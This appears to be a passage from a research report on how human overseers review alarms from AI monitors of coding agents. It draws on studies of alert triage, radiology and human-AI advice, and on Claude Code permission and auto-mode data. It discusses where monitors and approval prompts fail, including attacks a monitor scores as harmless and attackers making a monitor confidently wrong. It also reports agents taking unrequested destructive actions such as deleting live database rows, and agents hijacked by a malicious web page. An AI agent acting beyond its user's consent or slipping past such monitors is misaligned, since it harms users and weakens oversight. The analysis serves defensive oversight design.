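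Analysts can also reach the right answer without understanding the case. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 staff of a security operations centre to judge real alarms. They were right 83% of the time but rarely gave a correct justification. Similarly, an overseer may be right to dismiss a session but give a bad reason, which could mislead an AI company that uses it to adjust the monitor.

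Ranking is only one of the ways these centres manage alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, describes four stages between detection and human investigation. Software filters out some alerts, prioritises the rest, groups those that belong to the same incident, and helps the analyst investigate. Because filtering comes first, even a perfect ranking will miss an attack whose alert has been filtered out.

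How alerts are grouped can matter as much as how they are ranked. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) is about a method in which software adds up minor signals about the same user or machine and alerts an analyst when the total is high enough. An AI monitor could do the same for an agent that reads an unusual file, opens a new network connection and deletes a log. Together, these steps could belong near the top of the queue even though each might rank too low on its own for anyone to see it.

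Researchers can test a ranking method on old alerts without involving analysts. They can calculate how many known attacks would have been in the top 100, but this assumes that analysts follow the order and judge every case correctly. However, Moosmann and colleagues' participants got about one alarm in six wrong. The test also leaves out attacks that nobody discovered.

### Child-welfare scores that were sometimes wrong

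In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a risk model gave them a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was in the top three levels, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because the software had miscalculated some of the model's inputs, often by recording past events as zero.

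De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to study whether staff followed wrong scores. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced and recalculated what the scores should have been. Staff investigated about 45% of calls in both periods, probably because the county lacked the resources to investigate more, but the tool changed which calls they chose. Among calls whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after.

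Staff often overrode the tool. They declined to investigate 34% of the calls marked as mandatory, and 43% of those marked only because of the error. They also noticed many scores that were too low. Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators later offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

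This is encouraging evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes under real pressure, but staff had heard the call, could look up the records the software had misread, and had learned the job before the tool existed. An overseer who sees only a monitor's summary would lack that independent information. The researchers couldn't vary these conditions, so they can't tell which mattered. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, and even the correct scores were only predictions.

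The hotline also differs from a long ranked list because staff considered every call, whatever its score, and investigated around 30% of those with the lowest displayed scores. In a queue of 1,018 alarms with time for 100, nobody would have opened those cases, so the staff's skill at spotting errors would not have helped.

### What a ranked list can hide

A detector's misses become more dangerous when it also controls the order in which scans are read. If the software wrongly labels a scan normal, every new suspicious scan goes ahead of it, whereas in a queue that runs in order of arrival it would keep its place. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated this for a German university hospital. Ranking cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 80 to 36 minutes, but the longest wait rose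 from about 15 hours to between 20 and 22, depending on the simulation. Moving any scan to the front once it had waited a set time brought the longest wait down to about 16 hours.

A waiting limit works for a hospital that eventually reads every scan, but it wouldn't work for overseers who leave 918 alarms unread every day. Within a few days, more alarms would reach the limit than anyone could examine, and the overseers would be back to reading alarms in order of arrival. The company has to decide openly to leave some cases unread, and then find out what it is missing.

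The overseers' own results won't reveal attacks that the monitor scores too low. In the earlier example, they find about 13 serious sessions among the top 100 each day, which might convince everyone that the monitor works well. If a new kind of attack always gets a low score, nobody opens those sessions and the results look the same. The problem gets worse if the designers retrain the monitor and count unread sessions as harmless, because this trains it to give similar attacks low scores.

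People may also mistake a high position for a high probability, even on a day when everything on the list is probably harmless. The child-welfare scores could be misread in the same way. They came from dividing predicted risks into 20 groups of equal size, so a score of 20 meant that a child's predicted risk was in the highest twentieth, not that harm was nearly certain.

A list of the top 100 cases is the same length on a quiet day as on the day of a large attack. If the monitor's probabilities are calibrated, the company can tell the two apart by adding up the probabilities of the cases below the cutoff, which gives the expected number of serious sessions left unread. That number is about 4.6 on the ordinary day in the example and more than 160 on the day when a malicious web page hijacks hundreds of agents. The company could set a level at which it adds more staff to the review or stops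 the agents.

Organisations with several detectors also have to decide how to combine their lists. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?*, a commentary on the Dallas study, Bhalla and O'Connor (2021) asked whether a head scan with one urgent finding should come before a chest X-ray with two. Scores from a data-theft monitor and a sabotage monitor are just as hard to compare, unless both are probabilities that the designers can multiply by the expected harm.

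### Sampling from the bottom of the list

Organisations usually learn about unread cases by examining some of them at random. The overseers could reserve 10 of their 100 daily examinations for randomly chosen alarms from below the cutoff. In the example, this would not reduce the number of serious cases they expect to find, because the alarms ranked 61st to 100th are no more likely to be serious than the ones below them. If the monitor separated serious cases from the rest better, the overseers would have to skip a few alarms that were more likely to be serious in order to learn about the lower-ranked ones.

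Sampling is good at detecting large failures. If a share *r* of the unread alarms is serious, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is about

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If a new attack raised that share from 0.5% to 5%, about 46 serious sessions a day would go unread. Ten random checks a day would have a 40% chance of finding at least one of them on the first day and a 92% chance within five days.

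It is much worse at showing that nothing is wrong. When a random sample of *n* cases contains no serious ones, the true share could be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). After 30 days and 300 checks that find nothing serious, that limit is 1%, or about nine serious sessions a day. Serious sessions are even harder to find among those the monitor never flagged. Only 2 of 98,982 were serious, so the overseers would need about 150,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, which would take about 40 years at ten checks a day.

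A company can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling some groups more heavily, as long as it records each case's chance of selection. Overseers might check one in 100 unread alarms and one in 10,000 unflagged sessions, or about 19 cases a day. Each serious session they found would count as 100 if it came from the unread alarms and 10,000 if it came from the unflagged sessions. These estimates are right on average, but a single discovery can change them by as much as 10,000.

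Targeted checks can help where random checks find too few problems. In the British X-ray trial, the AI and the radiologists disagreed on 28,261 images. Experts who reviewed them found something that needed action in 6,750, or 24%. A company could similarly send overseers the sessions on which two different monitors disagree most. That would find more problems per hour than random sampling, but it would never reveal an attack both monitors missed.

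Sampled cases should look like any others in the queue. An overseer who knows that a session came from the bottom of the list will expect it to be harmless and may only skim it. Cases that people have already dismissed should also be unmarked when they return for a second look. Pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed some of the "very severe" alerts that doctors had overridden. They recommended a change in 3.2% of these cases, and doctors accepted 79% of the recommendations. The yield was low, but without the review the hospital would have recorded those prescriptions only as overrides.

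## Experiments that vary what an AI tells a human judge

The order of a queue affects which cases overseers open. When they open one, the monitor can show them its verdict, its probability, its reasoning or only the evidence it found. Experiments on AI advice test these displays directly. People judge the same cases with different kinds of help, and researchers count their mistakes using the known correct answers.

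### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measure over-reliance and under-reliance on an AI by splitting the cases according to whether its answer was correct. Over-reliance means following the AI where it is wrong and the person alone would have done better. They measure it as the extra mistakes made on those cases by people who saw the AI's output, compared with people who worked alone. Any mistakes that people still make when the AI is right count as under-reliance, because they failed to use a correct answer.

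An AI's help can make the same people more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Suppose people working alone judge 70% of both kinds of case correctly. With help, they judge 85% correctly where the AI is right and 50% where it is wrong. They gain 15 percentage points on the first kind and lose 20 on the second, so the help improves their overall accuracy only if the AI is right in more than 57% of cases.

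Some experiments instead measure how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer. These figures are harder to interpret, because more agreement is an improvement only when the AI is right. Average accuracy can also be misleading because it weights missed problems and false alarms equally, so a display could raise accuracy and still lead overseers to miss more attacks.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

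Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed comparison of displays, using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. A language model then checked each one by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached the most common verdict.

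The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers, whom the researchers had not selected for skill at fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the vote, which is still below the AI.)

The researchers then kept the AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote for the other 280 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3%, higher than people or the AI had achieved alone. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

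This result is less common than it may sound. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. People find it especially hard to improve on the AI's judgments when the AI is the better judge. Routing by confidence avoids this problem by picking out the cases where the AI is not the better judge.

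The division of work also meant that people never checked many of the AI's errors. The accuracy figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, of which about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. The other 125 or so were among the 1,638 sentences that no person checked. Even if people had judged every uncertain sentence perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5%. Similarly, if cases are routed by confidence and a monitor confidently rates an attack as harmless, overseers would find that attack only through random checks.

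A company that copied this rule unchanged would also send the wrong cases to people. The rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so it selects cases near 50%. It would count a session with a 6% probability of being serious as confidently harmless, although an overseer whose cost-loss threshold is 2% should examine it. In monitoring, the cases that most need a human are those near the overseer's threshold.

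The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, so the gain could be smaller on new material. They also used a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and online workers may outperform newer models in fewer cases.

### Nine displays of the same fact-check

For the next experiment, the researchers divided online workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without AI, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, along with warnings that it could be misleading. The results below are for the 280 low-confidence sentences and compare each group with the people who worked alone:

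| What people saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, compared with 71.3% alone) | No significant difference (64.0%, compared with 61.5% alone) |
| Quotations and reasoning, with or without confidence | Better | No significant difference |
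| Verdict alone | Better | No significant difference |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposing arguments | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Across all 280 sentences, only search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy, to 73.3%. The paper gives the accuracy of people working alone as 69.3% in a caption and 67.3% elsewhere. The lower figure matches its separate results for sentences the AI got right and wrong.

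The quotations came word for word from web pages, and people had to draw their own conclusions. Adding reasoning and a verdict helped more when the AI was right, but the reported averages imply that accuracy fell to about 45% when it was wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The success of the quotations fits the 2024 meta-analysis. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, it found that people and AI are more likely to do well together when the people are the better judges and when the AI does only part of the task. Both conditions held here, because the AI did the searching and left the judging to people.

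The table doesn't show that a verdict alone is safer than a verdict with a confidence figure. Where the AI was wrong, a verdict with confidence reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 30%, which was just significant (p = 0.042). Another display reduced the odds by about 29%, which was not significant. A small difference in the data could have made both results significant, or neither. To show that confidence figures do damage, the researchers would have to compare verdicts with and without them directly, and they don't report such a test for the cases where the AI was wrong.

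Showing people two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed them. This display had about twice as much text as the next longest, so people may have ignored it. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

A monitor could use the successful display by choosing and ordering cases with its score, then showing the overseer the relevant commands and results from the log without its own conclusion. The software could guarantee that these excerpts were exact, as it did with the quotations, but not that they were the right ones to show. Some lines in an agent's log are also the agent's own account of what it did, which may be inaccurate.

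### Reasoning and private knowledge

An overseer may have information that the monitor lacks, such as another team's agreement to share its access key. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how seeing an AI's reasoning affects people's use of such information. The 752 participants predicted whether job candidates would be hired. For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, people also had a rating for personality, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it.

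The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw only the AI's recommendation, 16.2 points among those who also saw brief reasoning, and 15.0 points among those who saw a longer version. People who saw either version of the reasoning agreed with the AI about 81–82% of the time, compared with 77% for those who saw only the recommendation, even though they knew what the AI was missing. The brief reasoning wasn't noticeably less persuasive than the longer version.

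The loss of two or three points is small compared with the value of the extra rating, so people still used most of what they knew. But they had recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's, so overseers who read a monitor's explanation before the log might be influenced more.

### Practice, pay and time

Jain and colleagues then combined routing with their best display, which showed people search results and quotations. When people using this display voted on the 280 uncertain sentences, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had worked without help. But the researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so many of these people had more practice than those behind the 89.3% figure.

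A later round suggests that practice explains much of the improvement. By then, the accuracy of people working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. With routing, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with search results and quotations, so the display that had helped earlier no longer made a meaningful difference.

The fullest display had become harmful for practised people. Those who saw the quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence judged 70.0% of the uncertain sentences correctly, compared with 74.1% for those who worked alone. Overseers who do the job every day will probably resemble the practised group more than the beginners. A company that tests a display on new staff should therefore test it again some months later.

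In another version, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it. They may not have realised they were making mistakes that more effort could prevent. People working alone did better on the sentences the AI got wrong, at 67.1% compared with 61.4%, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

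All the displays made people slower. Search results on their own took the longest, and quotations also added a lot of time. In the round that produced the 91.3% figure, people checked 14.8 sentences an hour. The display that makes people most accurate may not produce the most correct judgments per hour, which matters more to overseers with 1,018 alarms.

The researchers did not vary how much time people had. Hurried overseers might skip the quotations and look for a verdict, and a display that depends on careful reading would then lose much of its benefit. But a wrong verdict could be even more misleading if they accepted it without checking.

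### Why AI probabilities did not help radiologists

Fact-checkers hired online might use AI advice poorly because they lack expertise. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and give the probability of each possible abnormality. In some cases the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the average judgement of five specialists.

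The AI distinguished patients with an abnormality from those without better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an AUC of 0.85. Statistically combining the radiologists' answers with the AI's probabilities gave an AUC of 0.88, so together they contained more information than either alone. But seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, while seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

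The radiologists' answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's probabilities. This made their answers better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but worse when its probability was in the middle of the range, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two errors, which they estimated from cases that the same radiologist had judged both with and without the AI. They fitted the formula

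log(odds after seeing the AI) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds before).

The strength of the evidence is how much more often the AI gives such a probability to patients with the abnormality than to patients without it. For someone who followed Bayes' rule, *b* and *d* would both equal 1. The radiologists' estimated values were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so they gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. The researchers call this automation neglect.

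The other error is to treat the AI's evidence as independent of one's own. Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 20% likely, and the AI gives a probability that is five times as common among patients who have the abnormality as among those who don't. If the AI's evidence were all new, the odds would rise from 1:4 to 5:4, or 56%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would answer about 31%. But if the AI had only detected the same shadow the radiologist had already considered, the right answer would still be 20%, and 31% would be an overreaction even though the radiologist gave the AI's evidence too little weight.

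In this model, automation neglect alone could not have made the radiologists worse off, because a person who adjusts their judgment too little in the right direction still benefits. Counting shared evidence twice can do harm because it can shift their judgment in the wrong direction. Such double counting violates one of the assumptions behind Blackwell's guarantee, that the decision-maker uses the report correctly.

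The risk may be high in monitoring, because an overseer usually reads the same log that the monitor has scored. If the monitor reports a 10% probability mainly because an agent used another team's access key, an overseer who then finds the key in the log may treat it as further evidence and raise the estimate, though the monitor has already counted it. Listing the main facts behind the probability might prevent this, but the radiology experiment did not test such a list.

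In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model how the harm from counting shared evidence twice depends on how much evidence the person and the AI share. When there is little overlap, the person still benefits from AI advice. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a strong one helps. When the overlap is large, AI advice is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. By this reasoning, overseers who can learn things that aren't in the log, for example by asking the team that owns the key, are more useful than those who only reread it.

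### Sharing the work or sharing the probability

Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologists' results to calculate how best to divide cases between radiologists and the AI at each AI probability, counting both errors and the cost of radiologists' time. For one common abnormality, they found that if a miss was serious enough, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's probability, and the AI should decide the rest alone. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would have gone to a radiologist who could see the AI's probability.

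About 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI, so a single rule may not suit everyone. The experiment also doesn't show that a verdict would have worked better, because it compared a probability only with no advice.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied the same choice with online fact-checkers. They tested policies that automate some cases and vary how much people learn about the AI's prediction in the others. Their 2024 plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, called for 2,000 participants in the second round, each to assess eight claims under each display.

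People again gave the AI too little weight, more because they were overconfident in their own judgement than because they doubted the AI. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people along with its full prediction, including the probability. Unlike in the radiology experiment, showing the probability for uncertain cases helped, but the benefit over dividing the cases without showing people the prediction was negligible.

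The experiments conflict on whether to show the AI's probability in uncertain cases, but in both, deciding who handles each case mattered more. Jain and colleagues similarly found that practised raters gained from routing but not from any display. A company might improve its oversight more by choosing the right cases for overseers than by improving how those cases are displayed. But it can't simply let the AI settle every confident case, as these policies do. That may be acceptable when the aim is average accuracy, but an attacker would try to make the monitor confident in a wrong verdict.

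### A verdict with its past accuracy

If people trust their own judgement too much, telling them how accurate the AI has been might help. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, tested this with 377 people. ("DGP" is short for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer.

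Half of the participants knew nothing about the AI's accuracy. The researchers told the other half that it was right about 76% of the time. This group also saw, with each verdict, that the AI correctly classified 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

The extra information did not significantly change how people revised their answers or their final accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. By that measure, participants overall were right 61.8% of the time before the verdict and 66.2% after it. About nine in ten would have done better by copying the AI.

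Telling people how often the AI was right barely changed their estimates of its accuracy. When asked afterwards, people who had read the correct figure answered 68% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. They may have discounted the figure because it conflicted with their own impressions, or they may have stopped reading it, since the typical participant finished each round in seven seconds.

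The screen also showed the wrong kind of figure with each verdict. A person who sees "Under 21" needs to know how often that verdict is right, which was 80% of the time in this experiment. The screen instead showed how often the AI recognised people who were under 21. People who saw that figure estimated that the "Under 21" verdict was right only 62% of the time.

Confusing the two figures did little harm here, because half of the faces were over 21 and the figures were similar. In monitoring, the difference could be much larger. The monitor in the earlier example catches 90% of serious sessions, but only 1.8% of its alarms are true. An overseer who sees "90% accurate" beside an alarm could be badly misled, so a company that adds a track record to a verdict should give the positive predictive value.

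Even the right figure would be the same for every alarm, so it could help overseers decide how much attention alarms deserve in general, but not which alarm to open first.

People did respond to the verdict when it surprised them. Those who had been nearly certain that a person was under 21 raised their average estimate of the chance that the person was over 21 from 2.5% to 31.8% after an "Over 21" verdict. They barely changed their estimates when the verdict agreed with a confident answer. An overseer who is sure that a session is harmless may therefore still reconsider when the monitor flags it, at least if such disagreements are uncommon, which they would not be with 1,000 false alarms a day.

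Participants had 60 seconds for each round and exceeded that limit in only about 0.1% of rounds. The researchers did not vary the limit, so this experiment does not measure the effect of time pressure either.

### Withholding advice that may be wrong

An AI can withhold the advice that is most likely to be wrong, instead of showing people how reliable its advice is. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians at hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients who were struggling to breathe and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, for heart failure and for chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

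Each clinician first judged three patients alone. For six more, one group saw the AI's scores for all three conditions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful. These are the results for the potentially harmful scores, nearly all of which were wrong:

| | Clinicians alone | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
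|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, as a share of absent conditions | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, as a share of conditions present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice led clinicians to give more unnecessary treatment and miss more conditions. Withholding that advice removed the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed about as many conditions as when they saw it, and significantly more than when they worked without AI.

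The clinicians seem to have treated the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in the group had confirmed beforehand that the AI might or might not think the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. They may also have missed the condition because those with visible scores came to mind more easily. Misses rose by only about 2 percentage points among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 among the rest. This comparison was exploratory, and those 78 also differed from the rest in age and training.

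The cases without AI always came first, which weakens the comparison with working alone because tiredness or practice could have affected the later cases. Tiredness or practice can't easily explain the difference between the two AI groups in unnecessary treatment, since both groups saw their AI cases at the same point.

The experiment also gave withholding an unrealistic advantage. The researchers used the true diagnoses to identify every wrong score and then added a few correct scores to the withheld set. A real system has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong, so it would show some wrong advice and withhold more correct advice.

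If an AI monitor gives no score, overseers may assume nothing is wrong. But the monitor might have been unable to judge the session because part of the log was missing or the session was too unfamiliar. If the report scores data theft but leaves sabotage blank, the overseer may look for data theft and forget sabotage. A separate label such as "not assessed: review needed" might work better, though the message in Jabbour and colleagues' study was already explicit and did not prevent the extra misses. Requiring the overseer to record a decision about sabotage before closing the case may not be enough either, because the clinicians in that study had to decide about every condition and still missed more.

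### Whether to show calibrated probabilities

A calibrated probability is the right number to show someone who uses it correctly. People often misuse probabilities, so a designer could consider adjusting the number they see to improve their decisions.

Showing confidence can do harm when the AI is poor. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to identify objects in noisy images. After making a first guess, some saw the AI's top choice. Others saw all 16 possible answers, shaded by the probability the AI assigned to each. This comes close to comparing a verdict with a set of probabilities, although the shaded display also revealed the AI's second and third choices.

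The shaded display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% when the AI was better than most people and lowered them by 23% when it was worse than most people. It made no significant difference when the AI was about as good as people. The worst AI was also the worst calibrated, which may be why its confidence misled people, but the experiment can't separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. Graded alarms, by comparison, had helped people in some laboratory tasks and made no difference in others.

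Research on deliberately adjusted probabilities has reached different conclusions. According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that people can make more accurate decisions when an AI's probabilities are more extreme than they should be, because people then trust it more. The added trust could offset people's tendency to give AI advice too little weight. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez found that people use an AI's predictions best when its confidence is aligned with their own.

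*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* itself reports a benefit from less extreme probabilities, but for a different purpose. In this preregistered experiment, 300 beginners judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They first practised with the correct answers, then saw an AI's prediction after each of 100 judgements, and finally worked without any help. The AI was about 94% accurate in every group, but its predictions took three forms:

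- conservative probabilities, which were too close to 50% for such an accurate AI;
- calibrated probabilities, most of which were below 10% or above 90%;
- verdicts without a probability.

By the final test, calibration error (where 0 is perfect) had fallen from 0.063 to 0.041 among people who had seen conservative probabilities, but had hardly changed in the other two groups. Accuracy rose by about 3 or 4 percentage points in every group, with no measurable difference between them.

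The beginners were far too confident at first. Working with the conservative AI apparently made them less confident in general, but it didn't help them recognize which cells were hard to judge. The calibrated AI's confidence was justified, but it was too high for the beginners to copy, because they were right only about 70% of the time.

The experiment measured what people did after the AI was removed, so it is evidence about training and can't show which probabilities would have led to the best decisions while people could see them. It also used equal numbers of cancerous and harmless cells, and the same kind of adjustment could have very different effects when the problem is rare.

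The table applies two such adjustments to the three groups of alarms in the earlier example. One halves the logarithm of the odds, which moves every probability towards 50%, and the other doubles it:

| Calibrated probability | Alarms | Moved towards 50% | Moved away from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 67% | 94% |
| 10% | 50 | 25% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 958 | 6.6% | 0.003% |

At a 2% threshold, 60 of the 1,018 alarms are worth examining. The conservative numbers would make all 1,018 seem worth examining, and the extreme numbers would make only ten seem so. A ranked list would stay the same, as with the miscalibrated probabilities discussed earlier.

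It would be hard to adjust the displayed probabilities to exactly offset overseers' errors, because the radiologists varied in how much weight they gave the AI, and Google DeepMind's raters responded differently after practice. An adjustment that suited new staff could mislead experienced ones. Overseers who compared the probabilities with outcomes might also notice that the numbers were wrong and start to discount them.

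*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and adjusting it only openly and for a specific purpose. A company could follow this by using probabilities clearly labelled as softened in training exercises and calibrated ones in the live queue.

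## Evidence from monitors of AI agents in use

Coding agents can ask users to approve each command before it runs, which is a simple form of oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. The company suspected approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because so few need any thought, much as nurses may stop responding to alarms. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless.

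### A planted dangerous command

To test this, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, its classifier that allows or blocks each action without asking anyone:

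| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Testers stopped only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. If testers had also checked every command that the classifier allowed, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

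Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Turan knew of no measured fatigue curve for people who review agents' actions, and these figures provide at least a rough one. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random. Fatigue also can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early in a session.

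With over 1,000 testers, chance is a minor worry compared with the study's design. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may not have known which files mattered. Real users have more at stake, but they may have grown used to trusting the agent over months of harmless prompts, so it isn't obvious which group would do better.

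Each tester was given only one planted command, so the results also can't show whether a few testers were always careful or all of them were careful about one time in seven. A company could select careful overseers in the first case, but in the second it would have to reduce the number of prompts or give people better information. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so readers can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones.

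### What the prompts left out

The experiment compared a machine verdict that takes effect automatically with a prompt that contains no estimate of risk. Testers never saw the classifier's assessment, so the result doesn't show how people would perform if given a probability, a graded alert, a ranked list or a verdict they could overrule.

Asking a user to approve every command does not separate dangerous actions from harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. A user who has to approve them all sees 10,000 prompts, of which 0.1% are for dangerous actions. Now suppose that a classifier flags 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. If the software asked only about flagged actions, the user would see about 49 prompts, of which about 9 (18%) would be for dangerous actions and 40 for harmless ones.

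People would probably read 49 prompts more carefully than 10,000, given how participants in the alarm experiments responded to more reliable alarms. But a user who approved four of the nine dangerous actions would leave the system less safe than the classifier alone. Researchers could settle this by planting the same commands and adding the classifier's verdict or probability to some of the prompts.

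The false-block rate of 0.4% comes from Anthropic's earlier engineering post on auto mode, which reports a test of the classifier on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage rechecked the blocked actions and let most of the harmless ones through. The second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had blocked, raising the miss rate on 52 real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, so the 0.4% and the 89% may come from different versions.

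Actions that the first stage flags and the second clears would be a natural middle level in a graded alert. In the example above, that level would contain about 810 harmless actions and one dangerous one. Showing them to a user would make sense only if the benefit of stopping the dangerous action were about 800 times the burden of reading a prompt, and only if the user noticed the dangerous action after hundreds of harmless ones.

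In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. This suggests that human oversight could work better if the system prompted the user about that one point, since the user knows what they meant. A plain "allowed" verdict doesn't show that the user's agreement was in question, and an overseer on a central monitoring team would have to ask the user.

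### Rejected plans and skipped prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. This is plausible, because a plan comes at a natural pause and concerns what the user wants, while a permission prompt interrupts other work with a question about a technical detail.

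But a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and plans may need changing more often than commands do. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how well people detect danger. Planting a dangerous step in a plan would test that directly.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permissions. The experiment leaves these users out, so it may even overstate how much protection permission prompts give in practice.

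Anthropic also compared real manual approval and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A language model rated how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. In 6.3% of the manual approval sessions, the agent did something as serious as deleting rows from a live database without an explicit request, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weak support for the experiment's result, because users chose their own mode and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also omits any harm in sessions that the software didn't flag.

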